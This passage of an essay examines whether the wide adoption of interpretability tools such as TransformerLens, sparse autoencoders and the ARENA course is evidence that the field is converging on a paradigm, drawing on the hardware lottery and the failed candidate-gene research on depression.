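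The choice of models partly reinforces itself. *MIB* (2025), the benchmark on which learned directions beat SAE latents, uses four models, chosen partly for their prominence in mechanistic interpretability. One is GPT-2 small, although *MIB* warns that this model may rely on different mechanisms from larger ones. Anyone comparing a new method with the published scores now has to run it on these four models, which makes them even more prominent.

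Many newcomers to AI safety learn from the same free course, ARENA, whose exercises also teach software tools. *How ARENA course material gets made* explains that the introductory interpretability exercises also introduced TransformerLens, and that a later set had the secondary goal of introducing nnsight. Most of the exercises on superposition followed a single Anthropic paper. By August 2026, interpretability was the largest chapter, with 12 sets, according to Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*.

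Courses are hard to interpret as evidence because convergence should produce them too, on both Kuhn's account and Galison's. What a course covers helps separate the two explanations. Exercises on reading and changing activations fit almost any theory, while exercises that begin with superposition and build up to SAEs also teach a theory. *New ARENA material* suggests that the theory is not fixed, since the course has added probes and "activation oracles", models that answer questions about another model's activations.

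The people who run the courses, supervise fellows and build the tools also overlap. Callum McDougall, who wrote much of ARENA's interpretability material, later led the work on Gemma Scope 2. ARENA made its SAE exercises available outside the course after conversations with Neel Nanda and others in MATS, according to *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders*. MATS reports that a scholar from its summer 2024 cohort co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools. MATS has trained 446 fellows in four years, and about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 52% of that cohort's presentations featured interpretability.

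There is less evidence about funders. MATS partly acts as a funder, since it pays a stipend and computing costs, but this is much weaker evidence than Fujimura's count of cancer grants by year. The pressure to publish is easier to document. At the end of that winter programme, over 60% of scholars named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment. Someone in that position will probably prefer a toolkit that produces results in a few weeks, much as the young cancer researchers did.

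Conferences also put some pressure on researchers to use tools that are already popular. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes how NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019 and a required ethics statement in 2020. Three other large conferences later adopted these practices. Reviewers are right to ask for code and data, but researchers can satisfy them more easily with a public model and a standard library.

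Finally, one laboratory can set the agenda for many others. Anthropic published a mathematical framework for transformers, along with exercises, in its Transformer Circuits Thread in December 2021, and work on induction heads in March 2022. Its superposition paper followed later that year. ARENA built its exercises on that paper, and Sharkey dates the field's second wave from it. Much of the apparent agreement among newcomers may come from their having read the same few papers first.

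None of this evidence comes from asking researchers why they chose a tool, so it doesn't show how much each cause matters. But there are enough plausible causes that 0.6 looks, if anything, low for a free tool that runs on a cheap model.

### A hundred adopters with one teacher

Counting each laboratory as separate evidence can overstate the case for convergence, because it treats their adoptions of a tool as independent. If one adoption has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, ten independent ones would have a ratio of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and would raise the observer's probability from 0.30 to 0.96. A hundred would make convergence practically certain.

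Each laboratory's adoption of a tool counts as separate evidence only if the laboratory chose the tool independently. If a hundred researchers take the same course, we would expect nearly all of them to go on using the library it introduced, whether or not they are converging on anything. Most of the evidence comes from the course designers' choice of that library, and the researchers' own choices add little to it.

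Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview several members of one household. If any two of n answers have a correlation of ρ, the answers are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones for estimating an average. With a hundred answers and a correlation of 0.5, this is about 2. With a correlation of 0.1, it is about 9, and no number of additional answers could bring it above 10. Choosing a library is not the same as answering a survey, so this is only a rough guide, but even a fairly weak common influence greatly reduces what a large number of adopters can tell us.

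Some adopters' choices are still independent evidence about a tool. A researcher who learned TransformerLens on a course, tried two alternatives for a year and came back to it has made a separate judgement, as has one who gave it up. Download counts do not distinguish these people from those who never considered anything else.

### The hardware lottery

Common causes also affect which ideas people test. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

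The main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the approach took about three more decades to become widely accepted. Training a deep network consists largely of multiplying matrices, and the ordinary processors of the time were bad at this because they had to move data through a narrow channel to and from memory. Graphics processors, developed for video games and animation, could do many simple calculations at once. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. In a paper published a year later, the same task took two such cores and four graphics processors.

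Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students usually had to learn LISP or Prolog, programming languages that handle logical rules well. These languages suited symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules, while people working on neural networks mostly had to write in lower-level languages. Hooker thinks it is hard to separate symbolic AI's long popularity from how well it fitted these tools.

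The spread of a tool can be decent evidence that researchers agree on an approach while being poor evidence that the approach is the best one. An observer in 1980 who took the spread of LISP as a sign that AI researchers were converging on symbolic methods would have been largely right, but those methods later lost much of their ground to neural networks.

The lottery also makes good ideas look like failures. Capsule networks, a design for computer vision, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the specialised chips that most laboratories used. Hooker admits it is hard to know whether such an idea would have succeeded on other hardware. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) says that concentrating on what current machines do well can speed up progress but delay ideas that do not fit them.

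Interpretability tools work best on standard transformers. Many newer models, like Mixtral, send each token to only a few sub-networks, called experts. Barez and colleagues point out that patching an activation in such a model can change which experts the later layers choose. Researchers then cannot easily tell whether the output changed because of the information in the activation or because the model switched experts. If they respond by studying older designs, patching will keep its good record partly because they rarely use it where its results are hard to interpret.

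Convenience does not fully explain which methods researchers adopt. Fishman and Hancox-Li compare two ideas from biology that machine-learning researchers have mostly ignored. Networks whose neurons fire in brief spikes are difficult to run on standard hardware, so their neglect fits Hooker's account. But real neurons also transform each input separately, and few researchers have imitated this, even though it would often take a change to only one line of code. Fishman and Hancox-Li think this is because researchers were never trying to imitate brains, so in this case a shared aim explains the choice better than the tools do.

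Researchers can also shape the tools. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) cites Kuhn's point that scientists develop new tools under the influence of the existing paradigm, and it encourages researchers to help design future hardware. If several groups with different needs helped design a tool around one idea of what models contain, the design would be evidence of convergence even before anyone else adopted the tool.

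### Candidate genes for depression

In psychiatric genetics, a great many researchers shared a method, and most of what they found with it was wrong. Twin studies put the heritability of depression at about 37%. In the 1990s, nobody could cheaply scan the whole genome, so researchers tested a few "candidate" genes that they had biological reasons to suspect. The favourite was SLC6A4, which is involved in transporting serotonin. It has a longer and a shorter version, both common, and laboratories could easily tell them apart.

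Early studies found promising links, but attempts to repeat them had mixed results. In 2003, Avshalom Caspi and others reported that stressful events were more likely to lead to depression in people with the short version of the gene. This might explain the mixed results, because studies that ignored stress could miss the gene's effect. Their paper had over 8,000 citations by July 2018. *The Genetics of Major Depression* found that by 2013 researchers had tested almost 200 genes, many of them in several laboratories, and that few groups agreed.

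Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, tested the candidate gene approach to depression as a whole. They searched the literature for genes that had appeared in at least 10 studies of depression and found 18. For 16 of these, most studies had focused on one variant. They registered their main analyses in advance and used data from 621,214 people, with 62,138 to 443,264 in each analysis. They examined eight measures of depression, including diagnosis, current severity and number of episodes, and five measures of hardship, including childhood abuse and poverty.

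Border and colleagues also tested the old hypotheses against a lenient threshold. They required a p-value below 0.05 / 16, or about 0.003, while studies that scan the whole genome normally require one below 0.00000005. One variant had a detectable effect of its own. Each copy was associated with a 1.7% lower score for current severity, an effect so small that a study would need over 100,000 people to find it reliably. With 16 variants and eight measures, one would expect about 0.4 results like this by chance. No variant changed the effect of hardship. As a group, the 18 genes had no stronger link to depression than other genes did.

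Border and colleagues used simulations to test whether the large surveys could have missed real effects by measuring depression or hardship badly. They found that the surveys would almost certainly have detected effects of the size that small studies could find, even if coin tosses had determined half the diagnoses and half the reports of trauma. The survey data also clearly showed well-known effects, such as childhood trauma multiplying the odds of depression by about 1.66.

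They concluded that the earlier findings were false positives. Genes still influence depression, but Matthew Keller, the senior author, explained in University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019) that very many variants are involved and each has a minuscule effect. Laboratories could identify the candidate genes' variants well enough, but researchers were wrong about what those variants did. Researchers could also identify an attention head correctly and be wrong about what it does.

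### Warning signs in the pattern of use

Readers could have spotted the problem from how laboratories used the method, but not from how many used it. Border and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies from 2000 to 2009 on whether a gene and the environment act together. The median study had 345 participants, and 65% of studies reported positive results. A study would need about 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting even the strongest single variant from a later scan of the whole genome. By the usual approximation, a study of 345 people would detect that variant about 6% of the time, when chance alone gives a positive result 5% of the time. Studies this small should not have reported positive results so often unless the effects were far larger than any the big scans were finding.

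The same review found that 96% of new findings were statistically significant but only 27% of attempts to replicate them were. The failed replications also had larger samples than the successful ones, although larger studies should succeed more often when an effect is real.

Researchers also kept studying the same genes by changing their hypotheses. When the direct effects did not replicate, some looked for effects that depended on stress, and others tested different variants of the same genes. Either approach could have been right, but together they meant that almost no failure counted against a gene. The genes remained popular enough that *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a recent review, still had candidate-gene studies to assess. The review considered it statistically unlikely that any one common variant would reliably have the large effects those studies reported.

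Someone could look for these signs in interpretability. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often present hand-picked examples, leave out failures and don't compare their methods with simple baselines. Lee and colleagues add that several features can appear to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which one does. These problems resemble those in genetics, but interpretability researchers can rerun an experiment on the same checkpoint, while a geneticist who doubted a study of 345 people had to recruit thousands more.

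### The reply that sharing made the refutation possible

A defender of shared tools could fairly say that they also exposed the mistake. Because so many researchers had studied the same few variants, Border and colleagues could test most of the literature with one set of analyses, using two shared resources, the UK Biobank and the pooled data of the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium. The Biobank had not directly measured some of the most studied variants, including the one in SLC6A4, so Border and colleagues estimated them using other datasets that included them. If every laboratory had studied its own genes and used its own definition of depression, nobody could have refuted the findings all at once.

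This is a good argument for sharing tools, but a weaker one for treating their spread as evidence. The correction came 16 years after the paper by Caspi and colleagues, and meanwhile the method's popularity was no sign that its results were sound. The correction also depended on data and methods unlike those behind the original claims. Genome-wide scans, which look at millions of variants without favouring any gene, had already failed to pick out the candidate genes. More small studies of the same genes, published as selectively as before, would probably have prolonged the confusion.

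A shared tool makes an error easier to find if someone looks for it with a method that does not share the error. Counting the people who have seriously tried to refute a finding is therefore more useful than counting those who have used the tool behind it.

### Observations that would tell us more

Adoption by a rival with something to lose is better evidence than a download. Suppose a laboratory has built its own tools around the idea that neurons are a network's natural units, and then gives them up for a dictionary of features. The probability of this might be 0.3 if researchers are converging, but perhaps 0.05 if they are not. The ratio is 6, the same as for agreement between methods in the example above, and it would raise the probability of convergence from 0.30 to 0.72. Alibaba's decision to train its own suite of SAEs is a weaker example. It cost far more than a download, but the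 company had practical uses for latents whatever it believed about them.

Transfer to new kinds of model would also be informative, because a tool is often convenient only for the models it was built for. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field does seem to want general findings, in answer to the objection that an interpretability researcher needs to explain only one particular model, as a biographer explains one person. In 2020, for example, Chris Olah and others imagined a "periodic table" of visual features that recur across models. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have adapted steering, knowledge editing and some other techniques to models without standard attention, with varying success. For convergence, it matters whether the objects transfer along with the techniques, because if researchers have to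 redefine a circuit for every new architecture, only the software has transferred.

A third sign would be agreement on what counts as a mistake. Genome-wide studies have such agreement because researchers must meet the same strict threshold whichever gene they favour. Interpretability has nothing comparable yet. Researchers usually judge SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations, circuits by how much of a behaviour they recover and steering vectors by how much they change the output, even though people use all three for steering. Barez and colleagues propose common tests. For instance, researchers who claim that a component is necessary for a behaviour should compare the effect of removing it with the effect of removing random components of the same total size. Barez and colleagues admit that the thresholds for passing would be somewhat arbitrary and that running every test could be impractical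 for large studies.

Publishing such a list is easy, so it would be stronger evidence if a laboratory withdrew or weakened one of its own claims because it had failed a test set by others. Vishwarupe and colleagues want peer review of safety claims about advanced models to work in a similar way. Authors who could not show their evidence, even to confidential reviewers, would have to make a weaker claim.

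Perhaps the best sign that a paradigm is forming is that one group relies on another's results as well as its software. Zhang and Nanda did this when they judged variants of patching by whether each variant found the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. If those heads had been artifacts, the comparison would have meant little. The physicists Hacking described relied on electrons and positrons in the same way when they searched for quarks.

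Citations alone do not show whether one group's experiment depends on another group's finding. Barez and colleagues mention a 2026 proposal by Michael Lan and others for a shared platform to track and audit interpretability claims across papers. Researchers could use such a record to count how often one group builds on another's finding, and how often the later experiment then fails.
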